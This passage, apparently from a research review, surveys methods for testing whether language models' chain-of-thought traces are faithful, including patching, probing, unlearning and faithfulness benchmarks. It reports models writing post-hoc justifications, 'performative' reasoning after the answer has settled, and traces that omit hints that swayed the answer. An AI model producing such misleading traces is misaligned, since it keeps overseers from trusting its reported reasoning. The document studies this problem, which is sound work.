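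However, the method uses the correct answers to decide which patches succeeded. If the answer to a question is "yes", the successful states are those after which the model answered "yes", so their average may do little more than make it answer "yes" again. Averaging over a whole task would then cancel this effect, because the answer to some questions is "no". Two other results fit this explanation. Rotating towards the failed states lowered LLaMA's accuracy to 9%, well below guessing, as expected if those states favoured wrong answers. Accuracy also did not improve when the researchers used a model trained to predict the direction from the question alone.

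A direct check would be to build the direction in the same way with a wrong answer labeled as correct. If the model then gives that wrong answer just as reliably, the direction mostly reflects the labels.

This concern is strongest for questions with fixed options. On GSM8K, LLaMA wrote short calculations after the rotation, averaging 39 tokens instead of 179, and did about as well as with a full trace. In arithmetic, the copied states therefore most likely start the model on a suitable line of reasoning and only occasionally supply the answer.

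### Features and token scores

A hidden state combines many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks the state down into *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, which would let a researcher copy a single concept instead of the whole state.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) copied features from prompts with three worked examples into prompts that contained only a maths problem. This made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. Another possible explanation for the random features' success is that they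 trained a separate autoencoder for each type of prompt. Unless they used the same autoencoder for both runs, a feature in one need not match the feature with the same number in the other.

The experiment also changed only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it is evidence about the effect of worked examples but not about which tokens in a trace the model uses.

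Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, scored the trace tokens themselves. Their method, MIST, is meant to shorten traces by keeping only the most important tokens. If q is the question, t the trace, a the correct answer and hᵢ the hidden states at token i, it defines

necessity = log P(a | q, t) − log P(a | q, t with hᵢ set to zero)  
sufficiency = log P(a | q with hᵢ patched in) − log P(a | q)

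The second measure patches the token's states into a run without a trace, much as Mehrafarin and colleagues did. Calculating these values exactly requires a separate run for every token, so MIST estimates them from gradients, which describe how a small change in a state would affect the answer. Setting a state to zero is a large change, so the scores are better suited to ranking candidates than to measuring effects.

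The two rankings were almost unrelated. On 100 maths traces, their average rank correlation was −0.07, and the top 30% of tokens in one ranking included 28% of the top tokens in the other. Two random rankings would overlap by about 30%.

This helps explain why numbers did so badly in the patching experiments. When MIST kept half the tokens in GSM8K traces, it kept 75% of the numbers, a higher share than any competing method. In one trace, the tokens with high necessity included the price of $4, the quantity 30 and the total of $120, while those with high sufficiency included words about buying and spending. A later calculation needs the number 30, but a model without the trace can't work out how to solve the problem from the hidden state at "30".

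Necessity is therefore the more useful score for finding intermediate variables, but a stated answer that the model only has to copy, such as the $120, can still score high.

### Influence through punctuation and spaces

In open-ended tasks, a search limited to meaningful words may miss part of the computation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied moral judgements about anecdotes from Scruples, sometimes adding a suggestion that the anecdote's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly acknowledged the suggestion.

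Im and colleagues kept each response fixed, ran the model on it with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They then trained a small network to imitate the effect of the suggestion by changing hidden states in the middle of the model, and looked for the tokens where its changes mattered most.

Many of these tokens were spaces, line breaks, punctuation, or words from the question such as "wrong" and "author". In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens. The researchers then patched the original model's hidden states at the question and at these filler tokens. In one case, removing the suggestion's influence this way made Gemma more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" and less likely to use the word "suspicious".

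The network reproduced only 47.8% of the suggestion's effect in the DeepSeek model, so it may be missing other important tokens. Keeping the response fixed also prevents the suggestion from influencing the answer by changing the text. Macar and colleagues found that biased text can affect the answer even after the hint is removed, so the words probably matter too. For a trace like Tom's, it would be sensible to patch some punctuation and line breaks as well as the sentences about his lateness.

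### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting "vegetarians don't eat meat" from a chain of thought, or overwriting its hidden states, leaves the fact in the model's weights. The same is true of many commonsense steps, but not of a carry in a multiplication, which is specific to the current problem.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the content of a step from the weights:

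1. The model writes a trace, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely. They target only content words, because otherwise the model often lost the ability to write out its reasoning.
3. They ask the altered copy for an answer without a trace.
4. They repeat this for each sentence. If the answer changes for any of them, they count the trace as faithful.

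They also checked that the training did little other damage. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, the probability of the target sentence fell by 48.3% on average, while 95.7% of answers to other questions stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, barely changed.

The table compares unlearning with Lanham and colleagues' method of inserting a mistake into the text. It shows the share of traces for which at least one such change altered the answer.

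| Model | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistake | OpenBookQA, unlearning | OpenBookQA, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 30.7% | 32.3% | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.0% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 22.2% | 49.7% | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Unlearning changed more answers in six of the eight comparisons. The low figure for Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA may only mean that the unlearning was weak, since the probability of the target sentence fell by just 18.7%.

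Counting a trace as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer is also lenient. The traces averaged about five sentences. If unlearning one sentence changes an unrelated answer 4.3% of the time, as with LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, five separate attempts would change at least one such answer about 20% of the time. Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often when the unlearning was stronger, and took this as a sign that the traces were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning probably causes more accidental changes too. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence to the same degree would show how often answers change by accident.

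The altered model answers without a trace, so a changed answer suggests that the model uses the knowledge in the sentence when it answers directly. It doesn't show that the model uses the sentence itself when the sentence is in the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the measure applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. This excludes the questions where the trace changed the answer, which are the ones where its tokens are most likely to be intermediate variables.

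Unlearning could still help test for intermediate variables if the researcher gives the altered model the original trace. Suppose unlearning has removed the fact that vegetarians don't eat meat. If the model answers the question about the steak correctly when the trace includes the sentence stating this fact, and incorrectly when it doesn't, the model must be getting the fact from the trace.

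## Probing hidden states for values and early answers

Patching shows whether a hidden state affects the answer, but a researcher first has to decide which states to patch. Reading the states can help with this. It costs less than changing them, and repeating it along the trace shows roughly when a value or an answer becomes available. Researchers mostly use three methods:

- A *linear probe* gives each possible value v the score wᵥ · h + bᵥ, where h is the hidden state, and picks the value with the highest score. It learns the numbers in wᵥ and bᵥ from labelled examples.
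- The *logit lens* needs no training. A model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix to get scores for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to states from earlier layers.
- A forced answer is what the model writes when an answer cue interrupts the trace.

Suppose Mia's trace has only reached "Airlines ask passengers to arrive two hours early." If a probe for departure times already outputs "three o'clock", the model has probably worked out the answer before writing the remaining steps. But it may still work out the time again in those steps and use that result for its answer.

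A model may therefore not use a value that a probe can read from its hidden states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Features selected partly by activity level changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes often recovered relations between concepts from Qwen3 14B reasonably well, but changing the model's hidden states along the same directions only weakly affected its predictions.

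A failed probe doesn't prove that a value is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the value may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Larger probes can recover more, but they can also learn the task themselves, so researchers check whether the same probe does equally well with arbitrary labels.

### Arithmetic values during the trace

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) probed models on small systems of equations. One type of problem has the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?" The trace copies the first two equations, works out B = 5 and then A = 6, and leaves out C, which the answer doesn't need.

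All problems of one type had the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sums in common. The table shows the best probe accuracy across all layers and positions for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Variable | While reading the question | During the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A, the answer | 17.2% | 100% |
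| B, needed for A | 47.7% | 100% |
| C, not needed | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Nine models showed the same pattern for A and B on a similar problem without C. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute these values as they write and may avoid computing values they don't need. The first conclusion is convincing for A. The second is less certain, because B and C were about equally readable before the trace began. The later difference may arise simply because B appears in the trace and C doesn't.

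They also patched in hidden states from problems with different numbers. Patches to the trace often changed the final answer as predicted, but patches to the question had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question hardly affected the 5 that the model wrote later. The written trace still contained "2 + 3", so the model could add the numbers again. The model therefore seems to have made little use of the sum it had partly worked out while reading the question.

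### The answer or the next word

On a version of the problem without C, the probe for B passed 90% accuracy only about one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the value. At that point the hidden state has to contain the 5, because the model is about to write it. Such a late result makes sense for a calculation, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to know when the model's final answer became fixed.

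Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial problems in which a trace weighs several named candidates. They probed Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states at the token just before the trace first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet mentioned the right one. One probe of these states identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases, while another identified the final answer in only 22.1%, close to chance.

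In an exploratory test, they replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before a second candidate's name. The next name changed to the second candidate's in 70.0% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. Similarly, a probe for times could easily read "two" when Mia's trace is about to consider two o'clock and reject it.

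This isn't a general rule. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Han and colleagues used a probe that combines states from the whole trace so far. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy on the final letter was 62.8 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common letter, while its accuracy on the next letter to appear was only 23.0 points above the corresponding baseline. The final answer was also readable before the trace had mentioned any letter. The two experiments used different models, tasks, types of probe and positions, so the cause of the difference is unknown. A probe for the answer should at least be paired with one for the next candidate.

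### Answers before the trace

A probe can avoid most of this problem by reading the state before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the states that preceded "yes" answers, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the result as a direction:

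w = mean(h before "yes") − mean(h before "no")

A new state counts as closer to "yes" the more it points along w. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of their five models:

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | AUROC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
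| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge a sentence about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Check a logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to read from the hidden states where the trace helped most. This pattern also explains most of the apparent conflict with the arithmetic results. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can often answer the sports questions from what it already knows but has to work through the equations.

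But an answer that researchers can decode with a probe before the model writes its trace can still depend on that trace. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct trace for an anachronism question with a misleading one, all five models changed their answers more than half the time, even though the probes were almost perfect on that task.

The researchers then steered the models by adding w, or its opposite, to the hidden states during generation. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, steering towards "yes" made the model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accept a sentence it had previously judged implausible. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

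Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so the effect may come partly from pushing the model directly towards one option. In the Messi example, the false premise may also have caused the answer. Giving the altered trace to the model without steering would test this. If the model still accepts the sentence, the text alone is enough to produce the effect.

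Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. They also doubt that the direction represents a specific answer. When they applied the logit lens to it, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible", which a model could use in an intermediate step of its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### Recall questions and harder ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the traces of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually require several steps.

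Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers trained *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token in the trace so far. They compared these probes with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the partial trace and output the answer the trace indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rise in probe accuracy and the rise in monitor accuracy along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two benchmarks was smaller, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

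They call the early part of such traces "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it hadn't decided. That seems a little strong, since the monitor's instructions discouraged it from solving the question itself, so it had to wait for the text to indicate an answer. A gap will appear whenever a model can answer without writing a trace, even if nothing in the trace is misleading.

The same probes can be used to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Boppana and colleagues report that this cuts token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The figures differ somewhat in their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, where token use fell by 68% and 50% and the model retained 97% of its original performance on both benchmarks.

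A confident readout can still change. In one trace about the output of a Python 3 command, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. The model then distinguished the two versions and corrected its answer. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have kept the mistake. Sentences expressing backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation were about twice as common in traces where the probe wasn't confident throughout, so at least some of them probably reflect real uncertainty.

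Dalton similarly found that in arithmetic, probes could recover carries throughout a problem, but the answer the model gave on demand usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the trace. Garcia likewise found that fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems a model eventually solved were already solved after the first step.

### Text after the answer has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its trace and looked for the largest rise in confidence. Even though they excluded questions that the model answered correctly without a trace, GPT-OSS-20B typically settled on its answer 43% to 68% of the way through, and Gemma 4 26B after only 13% to 23%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually appeared quite suddenly.

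Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after this point has little or no influence on the answer, but their own test suggests a weaker claim. When they altered half of the numbers in the later text, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in only 72% of cases. When they altered half of the numbers in the earlier text instead, it kept its answer in 27% of cases. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the model had no later text in the second case, while in the first it could still use the intact earlier text.

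Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers across nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer's token and checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. Their measure is

agreement = share of steps where (probability > 0.3) matches (correct answer already stated)

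The two sides match when both are yes or both are no, which happened at 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues assigned the mismatches to five overlapping categories, and 58.0% of the assignments were to "confabulated steps", where the trace continues although the answer has apparently settled.

To test whether this text mattered, they replaced steps that fitted only this category with other text. Accuracy changed by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. This is the strongest part of the study because it involves an intervention. It shows that the answer didn't depend on those steps, although the model may still have read them.

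The 58.0% figure is less secure because Li and colleagues describe a confabulated step as a mismatch at which the readout hardly changes. That description also fits a readout that stays low after the trace has stated the answer, which would suggest that the logit lens missed the answer. In 85% of these cases, they did not find that the model had settled on the answer at least two steps before writing it.

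The agreement scores also split oddly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Four models scored about 0.9, and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Differences in answer format might explain this split better than differences in reasoning.

The readout's main limitation for finding intermediate variables is that it follows only the correct answer's token. In Mia's trace, it would track "three" and miss "four", the time she should reach the airport. If the model first settled on two o'clock and later corrected itself, the readout would show only that "three" had been unlikely. A step could therefore store a value that the next step uses without changing the readout.

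### Values behind dots

Unlike most of the text discussed so far, filler tokens don't name the value that researchers are looking for. One task in Pfau and Merrill's experiments was to decide whether any three numbers in a list have a sum ending in 0. For the list 3, 4, 9, 8, the answer is yes, because 3 + 9 + 8 = 20.

A model can solve this with dots by storing the sum of one pair at each dot. For example, one dot holds 3 + 9, which ends in 2, and the next layer checks whether the list contains an 8. No sum depends on another, so the model can compute them all at once. Dots therefore let the model do more work in parallel, but they can't replace a long sequence in which each step depends on the one before.

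*Reading Between the Dots* looked for stored values in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The gain was only three points on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, but the logit lens showed the first number at early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing.

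The researchers also copied the stored states at the dots from one question to another. For sums with 100 dots that combined one recalled fact with a given number, this raised the source question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried values that affected the answer, but the model could usually rely on the question instead.

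They then tried to recover the values without knowing them in advance. They combined the logit lens readings from all the dots, kept the 50 highest-ranking tokens, and asked a second language model, which never saw the question, what the first had been working on. In the best version, the second model recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the examples that the first model answered correctly.

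Two controls show that the judge's success depended largely on the words in the list. For the sums of atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, the top two numeric tokens were the correct numbers 35.2% of the time, while the judge named both correct numbers 82.3% of the time. When the researchers removed all the words from the list, the judge's rate fell to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers 39.2% of the time.

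The researchers conclude that the judge selects from values in the list, but in those 39.2% of cases it must have supplied the numbers itself, presumably by recognising the names of elements and recalling their atomic numbers. On the equations, where there was nothing to recall, the judge added almost nothing (82.6% compared with 82.1%).

### Training on the wrong traces

A trace can also consist of meaningful statements about the wrong problem. *Beyond Semantics* trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from traces of a search algorithm's steps on each maze, and others learned from the same traces shuffled between mazes, so that every trace described the wrong maze.

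Models trained only on solutions found a correct path 10.0% of the time on mazes like those in training. Adding correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and adding shuffled traces raised it to 83.3%, although the model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid one. In another pair of models, the one trained on shuffled traces scored 95.4% on an unfamiliar type of maze, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on correct traces. Shuffling only some of the traces reduced accuracy at first, so the researchers suggest that consistent training data matters more than correct meaning.

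This is strong evidence that a trace can help without describing the computation behind the answer, but it doesn't show that the trace's tokens are useless. The model may store information about the actual maze at tokens that name squares in a different maze, much as the larger models stored numbers at dots. The trace would then resemble the private code that Levy and colleagues imagined. To find out what the tokens stored, a researcher could train probes for squares on the correct path, then patch the states where those squares could be decoded.

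### Commonsense values without labels

A program can supply the labels a probe needs for mazes, sums and equations. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained probes to read how deeply brackets were nested, whether a statement was true, and which arithmetic operation a step used. A program can't supply labels for the trace about Tom and the dinner party.

Taking labels from the trace doesn't solve the problem. If Tom is labelled "to blame" whenever the trace says he was at fault, the probe may only learn to recognise words such as "fault" and "should have". Labels taken from the answer are equally poor, because the probe would then detect the conclusion and could miss everything that led to it.

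A better approach is to build the label into the questions. A researcher could write several hundred stories about late guests. The guest would be to blame in half of them, perhaps because he overslept, and blameless in the other half, perhaps because his train broke down. The researcher should train the probe on some causes of lateness and test it on others, such as a forgotten date or a road accident. If it still works, it probably detects something more general than the vocabulary. The researcher could then apply it to Tom's trace to see where blame becomes detectable.

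Even a successful probe would reflect the researcher's guess about what matters. The model might instead use rudeness or regret, which would usually go together with blame. A stronger test would be to record a prediction, then steer the states along the probe's direction only while the model writes the trace. If the model uses blame as Tom's trace suggests, making him seem less to blame should make "offended" more likely.

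A judge model could suggest candidates. Given "late", "sorry" and "awkward" from the logit lens, it might propose embarrassment, which none of these tokens names and the researcher hadn't considered. *Reading Between the Dots* mentions this possibility for goals and intentions, but its experiments cover only values with a known name or number.

The judge could infer the same explanation from what usually happens when someone arrives late for dinner, even if the hidden states gave it no useful information. A simple control is to give it the question with no tokens, or with tokens from an unrelated story. If it still proposes embarrassment, its suggestion is little evidence of what the model computed. The concept is worth testing with an intervention if the judge proposes it only when given the real tokens.

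## Testing faithfulness measures against known answers

Researchers often take a high score on tests like those above as a sign that a trace is faithful. To check this, they need traces whose faithfulness they can establish in some other way. Such traces are hard to find because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats all existing measures as proxies for something unknown.

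### Tasks that give the computation away

One solution is to design tasks in which the answer shows how the model must have reached it. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduced BonaFide, a benchmark of such tasks.

In an invented example of how this can produce a label, a prompt contains twelve prices, a request for their total, and a note giving the total as 417.36, although the correct total is 382.10. If the model answers 417.36, it almost certainly took the number from the note, because an addition error would hardly ever give exactly that figure. The trace is then unfaithful if it presents 417.36 as the sum of the prices, and faithful, at least on this point, if it attributes the number to the note.

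Measures that disturb the trace did badly on BonaFide. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) notes that some scored below chance, so they tended to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones. The invented task suggests how this could happen. Suppose the model makes up a sum that ends in 417.36 and then copies the sum's last line into the answer. Changing that line to 450 may well change the answer to 450, and the measure would then give the misleading trace a high score.

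This kind of label requires an answer that the model could hardly reach in any other way. The question about Tom has only two possible answers, that he would take offence or that he wouldn't, and the model could reach either in many ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the related criticism that such labels are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise to others.

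### Labels from expert readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, asked two experts to label more than 1,000 traces. Four models had written them in response to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness:

- post-hoc reasoning, where the trace justifies an answer that the model had already settled on
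- spurious chains, where the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer

The experts couldn't see the models' internal computation either, so they relied on signs in the text. The most common sign was a skipped step, which accounted for about 24% of the cases. But a model can carry out a step internally without writing it down, in which case the trace is only incomplete.

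The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 81 to 97 depending on the domain (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). However, this was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Two readers can also agree on how to interpret a trace and both be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods with these labels. Language models acting as judges did best overall, especially on traces from the two smaller open models. However, a judge reads the same text as the experts and probably looks for similar signs, so it could agree with them even where those signs are misleading about the underlying computation.

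### An audit of the expert labels

Angdembay and colleagues examined how these detection scores depend on whether the model's answer was right. They began with the benchmark's own step-removal measure. For a trace of T steps and an answer a, it is

score = (1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. The table lists the AUROC of this measure and of a judge model for distinguishing faithful traces from unfaithful ones.

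| Method | All answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Judge model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The step-removal scores cover 633 traces from two open models, and the judge's scores cover 1,303 traces from all four models. On the smaller set, the judge scored 0.771 overall, so the different samples don't explain the gap.

Step removal ranked the traces in the wrong order about two thirds of the time. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696 on the smaller set, better than any of the measures except the judge. The judge was less reliable when the answer was wrong, which is when a person would most want to know whether the trace is faithful. Its scores for individual models in those cases were only 0.60 to 0.66.

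Some of this may be because the experts probably knew which answers were wrong, and a wrong answer can make the reasoning before it look worse. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, but the counts in the original paper give 52%. The documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers until the maintainers corrected it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have treated right answers as wrong and vice versa.

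### Why step removal can reverse the order

Angdembay and colleagues propose that a model that can solve a problem can also work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has made up a justification for an answer it was given depends more on the exact text.

Suppose a model calculates a 15% tip on a bill of 80 by adding 8 and 4. If a researcher removes the step that gives the 4, the model can halve the 8 again, so the probability of 12 might fall only from 0.98 to 0.95. Now suppose the model can't solve a harder problem, but a hint supplies the answer and the model writes a derivation to match. If the researcher removes a step from the derivation, and the hint is no longer in the prompt, the probability of that answer might fall from 0.90 to 0.50. A measure based on the drop in probability would give the second trace a much higher score, although it is less faithful.

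The average scores fit this explanation. Among traces with right answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405. Faithful traces with wrong answers averaged 0.371, which also makes sense if the model couldn't solve those problems reliably.

The researchers found the same reversal without expert labels. They took problems a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint towards the correct answer. They kept the traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with traces from problems the model had solved without a hint. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

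But this comparison partly builds in the result, as they acknowledge, because the faithful traces all come from problems that the model could solve. The unfaithful label is also uncertain, because Llama solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems when they asked it once more without the hint. A better test of the explanation would measure how often the model solves each problem without a trace, then compare faithful and unfaithful traces for problems with similar success rates. If the explanation is right, most of the reversal should disappear.

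### When the labels disagree

A measure can do well on one set of labels and badly on another. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on both BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench. On Qwen3, forcing an early answer gave an AUROC of 0.766 on the TruthfulQA part of FaithCoT-Bench but only 0.528 on BonaFide. Information gain, a score based on token probabilities, reached only 0.577 on the TruthfulQA part but 0.847 on BonaFide. A probe of the hidden state in the middle of the trace reached 0.898 on BonaFide and 0.424 on LogiQA.

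The probe's high score on BonaFide may therefore reflect how the researchers constructed the tasks. Angdembay and colleagues give an example of this problem. They told seven models either to solve maths problems or to write a convincing justification for a given answer. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of trace in all seven models, with an AUROC as high as 0.81 in Qwen-2.5-7B. But when they applied the probes to the expert-labelled traces, they found no reliable signal.

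Probes trained on the hint-dependent traces did somewhat better. For Llama, they reached an average AUROC of 0.616 on expert-labelled traces with wrong answers, but they failed for Qwen when the training problems came from mathematics. Artificial unfaithful traces can evidently be easy to recognise and still differ from the unfaithfulness that the experts saw.

### Models with altered facts

Another way to obtain a known answer is to change what a model treats as true. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives the example of two versions of a model, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and another that treats London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version but not the second.

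They measured how often each test gave the faithful explanation a higher score. If F is the test, u the faithful explanation and v the unfaithful one, its *causal diagnosticity* is

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v)) + ½ P(F(u) = F(v))

so a test that assigns scores at random gets 0.5. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

| Test | Checking a fact | Counting objects | Reasoning in several steps |
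|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Cut it short | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |

Replacing the explanation with dots worked best overall. The 200 problems in the last column are the closest to commonsense reasoning, because Zaman and Srivastava built them from StrategyQA. None of the tests other than dot replacement did significantly better than chance on those problems.

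A fourth task used analogies between capital cities, but its results are hard to trust. The researchers checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the analogies, this happened less than half the time, so the model was probably not using the altered facts.

The dots also succeed because they look almost the same whichever explanation they replace, so the comparison mostly depends on which explanation makes the answer more likely. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the facts by putting new ones in the prompt. If the new fact is that Berlin is the capital of France, an explanation that matches it will support the answer better than one about London. The test can therefore detect an explanation that conflicts with the facts a model is using, which is easier than detecting a plausible story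 that fits them.

When Zaman and Srivastava looked only at whether the answer changed, the dots scored 0.500 on fact checking with Qwen. When they used the change in probability instead, the score rose to 0.828. Most pairs presumably tied in the first version because the answer stayed the same for both explanations.

### The dispute over hints

In another common test, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt as a hint. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

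Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain an answer. They consider a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. A trace that omits a hint that influenced the answer fails the last condition. They also cite cases in which a model wrote an incorrect intermediate result and later used the correct one without comment, so following the written steps literally would not produce the model's answer.

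Their first condition is unusual because it makes a trace unfaithful when the model uses a bad method and describes it accurately. Shen and colleagues' definition could count the same trace as faithful. The second condition would also be harsh in practice. It treats a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, but this also happens when the model corrects the altered statement.

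Zaman and Srivastava responded in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They agree that traces often leave out hints, as at least 80% did in their tests of three small models. But they argue that an omission may only make the trace incomplete. Other tests gave much more favourable results for the traces that left out the hint. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% of cases in one.

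Their most direct evidence separates the effect of a hint that passes through the trace from the effect that doesn't. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with a hint. Let c and cₕ be the traces that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = E[p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)]  
indirect effect = E[p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

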